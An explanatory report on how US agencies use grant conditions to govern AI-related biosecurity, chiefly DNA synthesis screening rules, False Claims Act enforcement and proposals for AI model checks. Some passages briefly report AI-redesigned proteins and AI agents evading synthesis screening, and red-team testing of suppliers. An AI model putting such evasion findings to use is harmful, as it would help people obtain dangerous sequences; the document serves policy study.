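# Safety conditions on federal research funding as a tool of AI governance

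## How research grants came to require DNA order screening

A funding condition is a requirement that a federal agency writes into the terms of a grant or contract. The recipient, usually a university or company rather than an individual scientist, accepts it in return for the money. US agencies attach such conditions to research money on matters including laboratory animal care and data sharing. Agencies can often add conditions under their existing powers, so the government can also use them to set safety practices in artificial intelligence without waiting for Congress. The clearest example so far is a rule that researchers who spend federal life-science money on made-to-order DNA must buy it from suppliers that screen their orders. The rule stems from a presidential order on AI.

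A regulation binds everyone who does what it covers, whereas a funding condition binds only those who take the money. Funding conditions also rank lower. HHS, the federal health department, sorts the rules on its grants into four levels and puts award-specific requirements in the lowest, alongside executive orders and agency guidance and below the Constitution, statutes and regulations. A procurement rule, by contrast, governs the government's own purchases, such as an army laboratory's orders for supplies. A grant for safety research pays for the work but does not require the recipient to adopt any safety practice, so a university could accept money to study how to detect dangerous DNA sequences and still order its own DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders.

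### Why an order on AI addressed DNA suppliers

Synthetic nucleic acids are DNA or RNA made to order. A customer sends a company the sequence of nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA and RNA) they want, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that demonstration. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily.

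HHS warned in guidance published in the Federal Register (2023) that a person who wants to do harm no longer needs the natural organism or genetic material taken from it. That person still needs a supplier, which can see both the sequence and the customer before the molecule exists. This is why Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic nucleic acids an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology.

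AI may make it easier to design harmful biological agents. Biological AI models, which are trained on biological data, can propose new proteins or genomes, but a design can't infect anyone until someone makes it into a molecule. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* describes the concern that AI-enabled designs could become harmful physical products. Suppliers can check orders before making the DNA, whichever software the customer used, so the government could require this check without first deciding how to regulate the models.

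In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter to the department's contracting and grants officers, summarizes the order's two instructions on synthetic nucleic acids, in Section 4.4(b). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to write a framework that would encourage suppliers to adopt thorough screening. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to make funding conditional, as far as the law allowed, on researchers using only suppliers that follow the framework. Neither instruction was addressed to suppliers, so the pressure on them would come from customers who could no longer spend federal money with suppliers that didn't follow the framework.

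### The 2024 Framework, from the award to the order

OSTP issued the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (the 2024 Framework) on April 29, 2024. OSTP (2024) gave funding agencies 180 days to impose the screening condition, so Northwestern University's *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* lists October 26, 2024 as the start date. In September, OSTP revised the 2024 Framework and gave researchers and institutions a grace period, which moved the start date to April 26, 2025.

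The Energy Department's letter of November 22, 2024, contains a condition that grants officers must insert in funding announcements and awards for life-science work. Recipients must obtain synthetic nucleic acids, and any device that can make them, from suppliers that attest to implementing the 2024 Framework. A recipient that passes part of the money to a subrecipient, such as a partner at another university, must write the same condition into the subaward. The letter covered new announcements and new awards, and it gave officers 30 days to put the condition into effect, which was about four months before the grace period ended. A companion letter from the Department of Energy (2024) dealt with contracts, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's contract has a clause with nearly identical wording.

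Next the lab has to find a supplier it may use. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), a guide for buyers, the lab can look for a self-attestation on the supplier's website or request one. A self-attestation is the supplier's own statement that it follows the rules, and no outside body tested whether it was true. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is only one paragraph long. Under OSTP's September revisions, someone with authority to answer for the company should sign the statement. The company should renew it by January 1 each year and must commit to telling customers if it stops following the framework.

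Once the lab places its order, the supplier checks who the customer is and compares every 200-nucleotide stretch of the ordered sequence with known "sequences of concern", which contribute to an organism's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's action. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), the companion guide for suppliers, lets them choose their screening software, though they should apply standards from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where they exist. If the ordered sequence contains a match, the supplier must also establish that the customer is legitimate, unless the matching sequence poses no known risk of disease or toxicity. It reports suspicious orders, keeps records and secures its data.

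Companies that sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own lab, also had to vet their buyers. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), they should confirm that the buyer has a legitimate need for synthetic nucleic acids and belongs to a legitimate institution with legal standing and a relevant purpose. Once the machine was in the lab, the supplier no longer saw what the buyer made with it.

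Under the definitions, a university core facility that makes and distributes DNA as a transactional service counts as a supplier, with all of a supplier's duties, but a scientist who sends DNA to a collaborator does not. The definitions also extend the condition to research abroad that a US agency funds.

The lab's 60-nucleotide fragments were too short to be covered. The Energy Department at first applied its condition only to nucleic acids of 200 nucleotides or more, and suppliers screened in windows of the same length. This left a gap, because a buyer can join short pieces into a long one. OSTP had addressed this by scheduling the threshold to fall to 50 nucleotides on October 13, 2026, which would bring fragments like the lab's under the rule.

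### A revoked order and a late replacement

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, three months before the condition was due to start at most agencies. The framework written under the order and the terms that agencies had already put into awards remained in place, so the condition still took effect on April 26. On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. Its DNA provision, as quoted by Rutgers University for its researchers, gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the 2024 Framework so that it took a "commonsense approach" and encouraged "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The Biden administration had used the same three adjectives to describe its aim, so the new administration was keeping that goal but reconsidering how to achieve it.

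In July 2025, a few weeks before the deadline, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a program for speeding up American AI development. The plan would require every institution with federal science funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points to the plan as a sign of the administration's support for screening. Two presidents of different parties had now put the same funding condition into their AI policy. But the deadline passed in early August, and the replacement did not come for another 15 months.

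Accounts differ on whether grantees had any obligation in the meantime, but the agencies' own documents indicate that they did. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the preparedness office in HHS, describes the 2024 requirements as a condition of receiving federal life-science funding. It carries a notice that agencies will revise or replace the framework, but no notice suspending it. The Energy Department's letter required its officers to include the term. By contrast, 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report that relays coverage in the magazine *Science*, describes screening before November 2026 as voluntary self-discipline and the new policy as the first to bind researchers.

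The best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, which had imposed the condition through its own notice, NOT-OD-25-012. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in response to the May 2025 order two days after Trump signed it, withdrew a different notice, on research whose results could be put to harmful use. It also ended the acceptance of applications for dangerous gain-of-function work, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. It did not withdraw the notice on DNA purchases. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, confirms that the DNA notice was still in force in November 2026 and would remain so until the new policy was fully in place.

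The 2024 condition bound grantees, at least at NIH and the Energy Department. The word "voluntary" better describes the suppliers' role, since no federal rule required companies to attest and those that did vouched for themselves. It is less clear how faithfully labs complied, because the notices record only what labs were required to do. Universities had some reason to put little effort into a rule that the government had promised to rewrite within 90 days.

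### The 2026 Policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (the 2026 Policy, numbered NSTM-6) on November 5, 2026. It replaces the 2024 Framework and, once fully in effect, will also supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance. Its main change is to replace suppliers' self-attestation with a formal verification system run by NIST, as described in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff in compliance.

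The rule still governs what recipients and subrecipients buy. If the same lab repeats its order in September 2027, its manager will check a public list of Adherent Suppliers, kept by HHS and the Department of Agriculture, instead of looking for a statement on a company's website. The lab may spend its federal life-science money on synthetic nucleic acids only with a company on that list. Penalties will also be heavier. A lab that violates the rule can lose its funding, and the violation can count against the whole university.

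The supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a Screener, the policy's term for a sequence-checking service that NIST has verified. Both the gene and the 60-nucleotide fragments meet that threshold. The supplier must also verify the customer, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years. Providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors can meet these requirements jointly.

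Under the 2024 Framework, a supplier could choose any screening software. Now NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test Screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization. A suspicious order can therefore reach investigators even if the supplier would have preferred not to report it.

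Makers of benchtop synthesizers face the largest change. The 2024 Framework covered the sale of the machine. Under the 2026 Policy, the machine must block any job that a verified Screener has not authorized, with limited offline use allowed under conditions that NIST has verified. If the lab buys such a synthesizer and enters its gene's sequence, the sequence is checked before printing starts, as it would have been at an outside supplier. The requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, worries about the many synthesizers already in use. The policy encourages trade-in and buy-back offers for those machines but does not require them.

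The duties arrive in stages over 340 days. According to Harvard Medical School's list of dates from the timetable NIH published on November 13, 2026, NIH's recipients must buy synthetic nucleic acids from Adherent Suppliers by July 13, 2027, and benchtop synthesizers by October 11, 2027, the last of the 340 days. Until then NIH's old notice applies, with a 50-nucleotide threshold that took effect on October 13, 2026, three weeks before the White House replaced the framework it came from. A lab that orders 60-nucleotide fragments on an NIH grant this winter must therefore buy them from a supplier that says it screens, but the supplier doesn't have to prove this until July 2027.

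## How a funding condition is enforced and what the law allows

A supplier's statement that it screens orders protects people only if someone can check it and act if it is false. To enforce the condition, the government needs a standard that defines adequate screening, a test against that standard, a certification that buyers can rely on, a way to detect breaches, and a penalty. These parts depend on each other, so even a heavy penalty won't deter suppliers if nobody can detect a breach.

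| Link | 2024 Framework | 2026 Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Supplier chooses its software and applies NIST standards where they exist | NIST writes the standards and keeps the list of sequences of concern |
| Test | None | NIST tests Screeners and suppliers, including with simulated attacks |
| Certification | Supplier's own signed statement | Place on a public list of Adherent Suppliers |
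| Detection | Supplier announces that it has stopped complying; keeps records for three years | Screeners and suppliers report flagged orders; suppliers keep records for at least eight years |
| Penalty | None specific to the condition | False Claims Act liability, loss of funds, up to five years of ineligibility |

### From a signature to a test

CDC, the federal public health agency, drafted a template for the 2024 self-attestation and estimated that it would take 20 minutes to complete. The signer vouches for the company only "to the best of my knowledge", and the company has 72 hours to announce that it has stopped following the framework. The form has no space for test results and lists no penalty for a false answer. The Department of Energy's award term itself included no penalty either, and a signed attestation satisfied it even if the supplier's software worked badly. General grant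 rules allowed an agency to refuse a cost or end an award over a breach, but the agency would have needed evidence that self-attestation did not provide.

While OSTP was rewriting the framework, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) called for audits, stress tests and red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers and try to get dangerous orders past a supplier. The 2026 Policy assigns the red-teaming to NIST.

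Such tests are useful only if companies accept what counts as passing. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, reported that NIST's test dataset was effective and matched industry's reading of the existing guidance, and that companies generally supported the pass and fail marks. This is decent evidence of agreement about known threats but weaker evidence about new ones. Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening tools missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After software updates, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. EBRC also wanted the definition of a sequence of concern to shift within 18 months from lists of regulated organisms toward the hazard of the sequence itself. NIST will therefore have to keep changing its test.

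Reports to the FBI mainly help investigators find dangerous customers. A lab that breaches the condition by buying from an unlisted company may have ordered something harmless, which no Screener would flag. The breach would appear in the university's purchasing records, where an auditor could compare the supplier's name with the public list. That is far easier than judging whether a 2024 attestation was honest, but someone still has to do it. The July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research (United States Government, 2026) provides for such checks by allowing a review body to audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

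### What a breach can cost

Section 7 of Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), sets the penalties. An agency may cut off a violator's current funding immediately and bar it from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The agency may also treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own, which gives a university a reason to watch what every lab buys. The recipient must agree that its compliance is "material to the Government's payment decisions", so a violation could lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

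Funding terms set safety requirements that statutes mostly do not. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond the program for certain listed pathogens and toxins.

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 in response to fraud in Civil War procurement. According to *The False Claims Act*, a review from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, it is unlawful to knowingly submit a false claim for payment to the government, to cause someone else to submit one, or to use a false record that is material to a claim. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. A university can therefore break the law by requesting grant money while violating a condition it has certified, even if it spends every dollar on research. Mondaq's *New NIH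 Certification Requirement May Pose Increased FCA Risk* describes this theory, known as false certification, as well established.

The Justice Department can sue under the False Claims Act, and so can a private person, often an insider such as a lab manager. The private plaintiff, called a relator, files the complaint under seal while the department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 (at 2025 rates) for each false claim. The relator usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the department takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. State universities are largely safe from private suits because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that relators cannot sue a state under the Act.

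Suppose a private university holds an NIH grant worth $500,000 a year. In late 2027 one of its labs places twelve $400 orders with a supplier that is not on the public list. If the lab manager misread the list, nobody acted knowingly and the Act does not apply, though NIH can still refuse to cover the $4,800 and use the penalties in the award. Now suppose instead that the manager warned the grants office, which ignored the warning and sent NIH four more quarterly requests for payment. The manager sues. The university would argue that the government lost at most $4,800, so it owes no more than $14,400 in tripled damages, plus roughly $57,000 to $114,000 in penalties for the four claims. The Justice Department could answer that NIH would have paid nothing that year had it known, so the loss is the full $500,000, or $1.5 million when tripled. A federal appeals court accepted the full value of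 the grant as the loss in a 2012 case about an NIH-funded training program at Cornell. But that program differed from the one the government had agreed to fund, whereas this lab did the research it promised.

A ban would cost the university far more than either sum. If it receives $100 million a year in federal life-science grants, five years of ineligibility would cost it up to $500 million. An agency is unlikely to impose a ban over $4,800 of DNA, and universities know this, so the lighter penalties probably matter more in practice.

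A False Claims Act case can fail even if the award calls the condition "material". The Supreme Court held in the Escobar case (2016) that the government's label does not by itself make a condition material, and Fox Rothschild's *FCA 101 Materiality* (2026) questions similar clauses in other executive orders for that reason. The government's behavior also matters, so universities will have a good defense if agencies learn that labs are buying from unlisted suppliers and keep paying the labs.

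Cybersecurity cases suggest how prosecutors might treat DNA suppliers. In a settlement with Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, the Justice Department asserted that claims to federal agencies were false even though no security breach had occurred, according to the National Law Review. On the same theory, a DNA supplier could be liable for misstating how it screens orders even if no dangerous order got through. However, a settlement sets no precedent, so a court might disagree.

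Much of this enforcement depends on private suits, because insiders see purchases that federal officials don't. Defendants have argued that these suits are unconstitutional, and a Florida judge agreed, reasoning that relators, the private parties who sue, wield the power of federal officers without a proper appointment. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *True Facts About False Claims*, 2026). It found that relators are not officers because they hold no continuing position, but it left two other constitutional arguments to the lower court. Every appeals court to decide the question has upheld private suits. Still, three Supreme Court justices have raised doubts, another challenge is pending in the Third Circuit, and Morrison Foerster expects the issue to reach the Supreme Court. If courts struck down private suits, the Justice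 Department could still bring cases, but it would have to find violations without paying insiders to report them.

### Money, staff and the next administration

NTI points out that NIST's duties under the 2026 Policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王, says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. NIH's July 2027 deadline leaves little time for delays, because a supplier cannot join the public list until it can use a NIST-verified Screener. If testing runs late, agencies would have to postpone the deadline, accept weaker proof or leave labs with few places to buy DNA.

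Universities also face a staff shortage. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, also quoted by 王, expects the policy to add enormously to biosafety officers' work. This would come on top of the work required by the July 2026 policy, which gives institutions with federal life-science funding until mid-January 2027 to set up a review committee of at least five members, appoint an official contact and start annual training. A short-staffed university may well check whether its procedures exist before it checks whether labs follow them.

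A later president can also revise or withdraw the 2026 Policy without Congress, and the text calls for a review at least every four years. Liability for past conduct is harder to remove, because plaintiffs generally have six years to bring a False Claims Act case. A false claim made in 2028 could therefore lead to a suit in 2033. But the Justice Department at that time would decide whether to join the suit and could ask the court to dismiss it.

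### Which conditions an agency may impose

The government turned to funding partly because it lacked other powers. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that the government has no authority to regulate the sale, use or transfer of most synthetic nucleic acids. Agencies also need authority to set grant conditions. They get it from the statutes Congress passed for each program and from government-wide grant regulations that let them write binding requirements into awards. A president can tell agencies how to use this authority but can't enlarge it. Executive Order 14292 cites a statute for its gain-of-function policy but none for DNA screening, so the screening condition rests on the agencies' general power to set award terms. That power probably covers a rule about how a lab buys its research materials, since the rule concerns how the recipient spends the grant.

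Courts have been less willing to uphold conditions further from the purpose of the money. In 2025 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the housing and transportation departments from attaching conditions about immigration enforcement and diversity programs to funding for a group of local governments. The judge found that Congress had probably not authorized the conditions.

*Be Careful What Certifications You Sign (Even Those You Don't Sign)* (Locaria and Siegel, 2026) describes how the administration has nonetheless kept adding certifications backed by the False Claims Act, often without the usual public comment. Some have survived, including one that requires recipients to certify that they run no illegal diversity programs. The Fourth Circuit appeals court lifted an injunction against it in February 2026, reasoning that it only required them to obey existing law. Two months later IBM agreed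 to pay about $17 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims over its diversity practices. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning doesn't apply to the DNA condition, because no other law requires a lab to use a listed supplier. The condition's defenders would have to show that agencies may create that duty themselves.

Recipients must also be able to tell what they are agreeing to. In a 1981 case about federal money for states, the Supreme Court held that Congress must state funding conditions unambiguously. A public list of suppliers makes the buyer's duty unusually clear. The executive order's requirement to comply "in all respects with the terms of this order" is much vaguer, so a university would have a stronger objection if an agency punished it under those words alone.

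A university that loses its funding may have trouble knowing which court to sue in. In August 2025 the Supreme Court indicated that researchers whose NIH grants had been canceled probably had to seek the money in the Court of Federal Claims, while a federal district court could hear their challenge to the guidance behind the cancellations. A funding dispute over DNA purchases could be divided between the two courts in the same way.

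The general grant regulations may also change. An executive order of August 2025 directed the White House budget office to revise them so that agencies could end discretionary grants "for convenience", even if the recipient had not breached the terms. A proposed rule on financial assistance followed in 2026, but it is not binding unless a final version takes effect. The power to end grants for convenience would let an agency drop a careless lab without proving that it had broken a safety condition. It would also weaken the incentive to comply, because the agency could drop a careful lab just as easily.

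### Conditions on publishing

The First Amendment limits funding conditions more tightly when they govern speech, such as what researchers may publish, than when they govern conduct, such as where researchers buy DNA. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may define what its program pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program.

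An agency could therefore fund a biological AI model on the condition that the lab tests it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The agency would have much more trouble requiring a university to hold back models that its staff build with private money. Cutting off funding in retaliation raises a similar problem. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment when it cut off more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard, which had rejected its demands on governance, hiring and admissions. The government appealed.

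Courts can strike down a condition that restricts publication even when it covers only the funded project. In 1991 a federal judge struck down an NIH contract clause that required Stanford researchers to get approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. The judge found the clause too vague about which results officials could suppress. A 1985 presidential directive also commits agencies to leave unclassified fundamental research open unless a statute provides otherwise, though a president could withdraw it.

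First Amendment protection also depends on what is published. A paper describing a model is plainly speech, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment covers source code too. Protection is less certain for a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because people can't read them as they read code. A court might therefore uphold a condition on releasing weights but strike down one on publishing the accompanying paper.

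The July 2026 policy already contains a limited version of such a condition. Before receiving money for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, a scientist must accept a plan to reduce the risks. The plan can include limits on sharing information and a requirement to notify journals before submitting a manuscript. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, so an agency that wanted similar limits on AI models would have to write a new term. The agency would have a stronger legal position if, before the researcher accepted the award, the term specified the covered models, the required tests and the official who decides on release.

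## Who proposes safety conditions on AI research funding

Many groups have proposed safety rules for AI in biology, but few would attach those rules to research funding. The proposal closest to the DNA rule concerns AI-enabled automated labs, where customers can send instructions over the internet and robots run the experiment. Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist, wrote it for *Bio x AI*, a collection of policy papers from the Federation of American Scientists.

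### Screening the customers of automated labs

Alexanian sees these labs as a second place, besides DNA synthesis, where a digital design becomes a physical organism. Remote access could let people misuse equipment that they would struggle to buy or program themselves. An AI system that runs experiments unsupervised could also make something dangerous by accident. For example, a virus that scientists had disabled so they could use it to carry genes might regain its ability to spread.

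She uses DNA screening policy as her model. The government identifies best practice, issues voluntary guidance, lets companies and researchers test it, and eventually requires federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that follow a framework based on it. She wrote after Executive Order 14110 but before the 2024 Framework appeared, so the funding requirement was still only planned, even for DNA. For automated labs, she formally recommends only guidance and supporting research. Following the same steps would eventually lead to a funding condition, but she sets no date for one.

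The guidance would cover the screening of both customers and experiments. Labs would verify every customer's identity and, for work with a higher risk of misuse, check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Lab staff already read automated protocols to catch runs that would fail, and the guidance would tell them when a protocol also needs a review for possible misuse. Labs would sequence the DNA of any organism a customer sends in to confirm that the label is correct, and would screen organisms engineered by an unsupervised system after some number of experimental cycles. If an AI system running the lab ordered a sequence of concern, a person might have to approve the order.

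Experiments are harder to screen than DNA orders because a protocol may not reveal what the experiment will produce, whereas a DNA order contains the sequence that the supplier needs to check. Alexanian acknowledges that biological systems are difficult to predict, and she wants the homeland security and defense departments to fund models that could spot a dangerous experiment as it runs. Major cloud lab companies already do some screening, but each does it differently, so an agency could not yet tell its grantees which labs meet the standard.

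### Checklists for biological AI models

Oliver Crook, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, proposed in the same collection that scientists report on the biological AI models they build. NIH would lead other life-science funders in writing a checklist for each of a model's research, development and deployment phases. Scientists would state the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its intended use, any known harmful uses and any steps taken to reduce them.

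A small committee at the scientist's institution would review each checklist, recommend changes and publish its proceedings. NIH and other funders would receive the signed checklist, and the public would see it when the project ended. Crook put the cost at $5 million, including $1.5 million for outside audits and research on how well the checklists worked.

This would give funders information and a chance to ask for changes. Crook does not say that NIH should withhold money from a lab that skips the checklist or ignores its committee, and he calls the plan self-governance. To limit the workload, he would have committees review only models that met the specifications in Executive Order 14110 or counted as dual-use research of concern, a federal category for work that others could readily misuse. Trump has since revoked the order, and the July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research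 replaced the dual-use rules, so anyone reviving the plan would have to define the covered models again.

Samuel Curtis of the nonprofit The Future Society comes closer to proposing a funding condition in his paper for the collection. He wants the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing power, to require its users to meet safety and security standards. Computing time is worth money, so this would be a condition on in-kind funding. Curtis is concerned with biological design, but the program serves AI researchers generally, and the same requirement could cover academic work on general-purpose AI.

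### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Crook later joined a group that wants stricter control. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that relying entirely on self-regulation is probably inappropriate for AI trained on pathogen data. They propose sorting new data into five levels. Most biological data would fall in the lowest and stay open. The highest would hold data showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Researchers could use data from the top two levels only inside a secure computing environment, and trained models could be required to undergo safety evaluations before leaving it.

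The case for controlling data rests on experiments in which two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses after developers left viral data out of their training. But developers can't rely on leaving data out if others can retrain the model on it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which researchers retrained Evo 2 on data from 110 viruses that infect humans, giving it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity. The five-level plan would not prevent such retraining, because it covers only newly created data and existing public sequences would remain available.

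Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board whose rules would bind all scientists, regardless of who funds them. They consider an NIH-only approach undesirable, but if Congress is slow, they would have NIH write the first version of the rules for the researchers it funds. NIH's rules on human subjects and genetic engineering also came before legislation, and the genetic engineering rules still bind only institutions that accept NIH grants. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the genetic engineering rules to all biohazards and strengthening the university biosafety committees that apply them. Crook had cited these committees as a model for the ones he proposes.

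Other groups would put conditions on funding for biological research but use different tools for AI. In 2025, NTI asked Congress to make agencies weigh biosecurity risks before they fund bioscience that others could misuse. For AI, it asked for at least $8 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to develop safety standards for biological uses. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, proposes making biosafety and biosecurity compliance a condition of federal research funding. For advanced AI models, it instead proposes regulation, with mandatory testing before release and rewards such as tax credits and preference in government purchasing. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI test biological design tools, including noncommercial ones, but does not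 make the tests a condition of grants.

Few proposals would put safety conditions on funding for general-purpose AI, probably because private money pays for most of its development. One is INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which came out of a dialogue among experts from the United States, China and other countries. It recommends that governments encourage investors to provide AI startups with training in biosecurity risks, adversarial testing and safeguards as a condition of funding. The funding would be private, and startups would have to accept training rather than pass a test.

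### Why the July 2026 policy leaves computer work alone

The government's own funding conditions apply to experiments and mostly leave out AI models. A United States Government policy of July 2026 bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Work with a biological agent can fall under the ban if it involves one of seven listed outcomes, such as helping the agent resist treatment or changing which species it infects, and could also seriously harm society. An independent federal panel must review any project that might produce one of these outcomes before an agency can fund it.

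The policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, so its subject includes work done wholly by computer (in silico research). It exempts building models and using them to design new biological agents from its ban, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The exemption ends when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a lab. A team can therefore spend a federal grant on a model that designs viruses, but needs a review before using federal money to make a virus that might be dangerous. OSTP must also convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet.

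The exemption fits the administration's wider policy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points to the Genesis Mission, a program launched in November 2025 to speed up American research with AI. Biotechnology is among the program's priorities.

There is also a scientific case for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that an AI-generated design may not work, and that the only way to find out is to build and test it. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet experimentally confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI. They also describe a randomized trial with 153 participants, in which access to AI did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks that modeled steps in making a virus. A ban would also stop useful work, because it is hard to separate good uses from bad. In FAS's collection,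 Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose write that a tool that predicts which viral mutations improve vaccine targeting can very likely also find the mutations that help a virus evade vaccines.

The trial used AI models from mid-2025, which later models have far surpassed. AI also helps much more on computer tasks. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks as novices with only the internet. In another set of tests, every AI agent beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading synthesis screening and programming laboratory robots. Researchers have also used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked.

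The exemption's main weakness is that the person who misuses a model may not be the person who built it. Federal review begins when a grantee proposes to make the dangerous agent. Someone without a federal grant who downloads a grantee's published model never submits a proposal. DNA screening is then the main remaining check, and AI can help design sequences that screening misses. Many such models are freely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail and found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

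The evidence supports keeping most computational biology outside a funding ban, but gives much less support for exempting it from every condition. An agency could let a lab build a virus-design model and require only testing before release, which would hinder research far less than a ban.

### Ethics reviews that control grant money

Stanford University has tried withholding money from AI researchers until they address the harm their work could do. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of its Ethics and Society Review. They created it because boards that review human-subjects research must disregard the long-range effects of applying the results, so they usually decline to review AI projects. A large AI institute at the university agreed not to release grants until the review was complete.

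Applicants described the risks their project posed to society, groups within it and the wider world, and explained how they would change the design to reduce those risks. The institute first chose, on merit, the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two faculty members then read each one and privately scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel could approve a project, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

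The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every one. Some of the resulting commitments were modest. One team was building sensors to detect stress at work, which employers or repressive governments could use for surveillance. The team agreed to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper from the project.

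Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent felt it had influenced their project's design. The 58 percent figure is imprecise because so few responded, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that a few researchers had applied because of the review. The survey is good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a condition, but it can't show whether the condition prevented any harm.

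By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024), whose grants the review controls. Deliberate misuse was a concern in 61 percent of the institute's projects. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, but someone could also use it to find poisons. After consulting federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the team concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and the review's staff began writing their own. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* still lists the review's recommendations among its selection criteria.

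A grant condition takes effect earlier than ethics checks at AI conferences, which happen once the research is finished. NeurIPS, a leading conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) finds that earlier studies of conference reviews did not examine whether those reviews shaped research.

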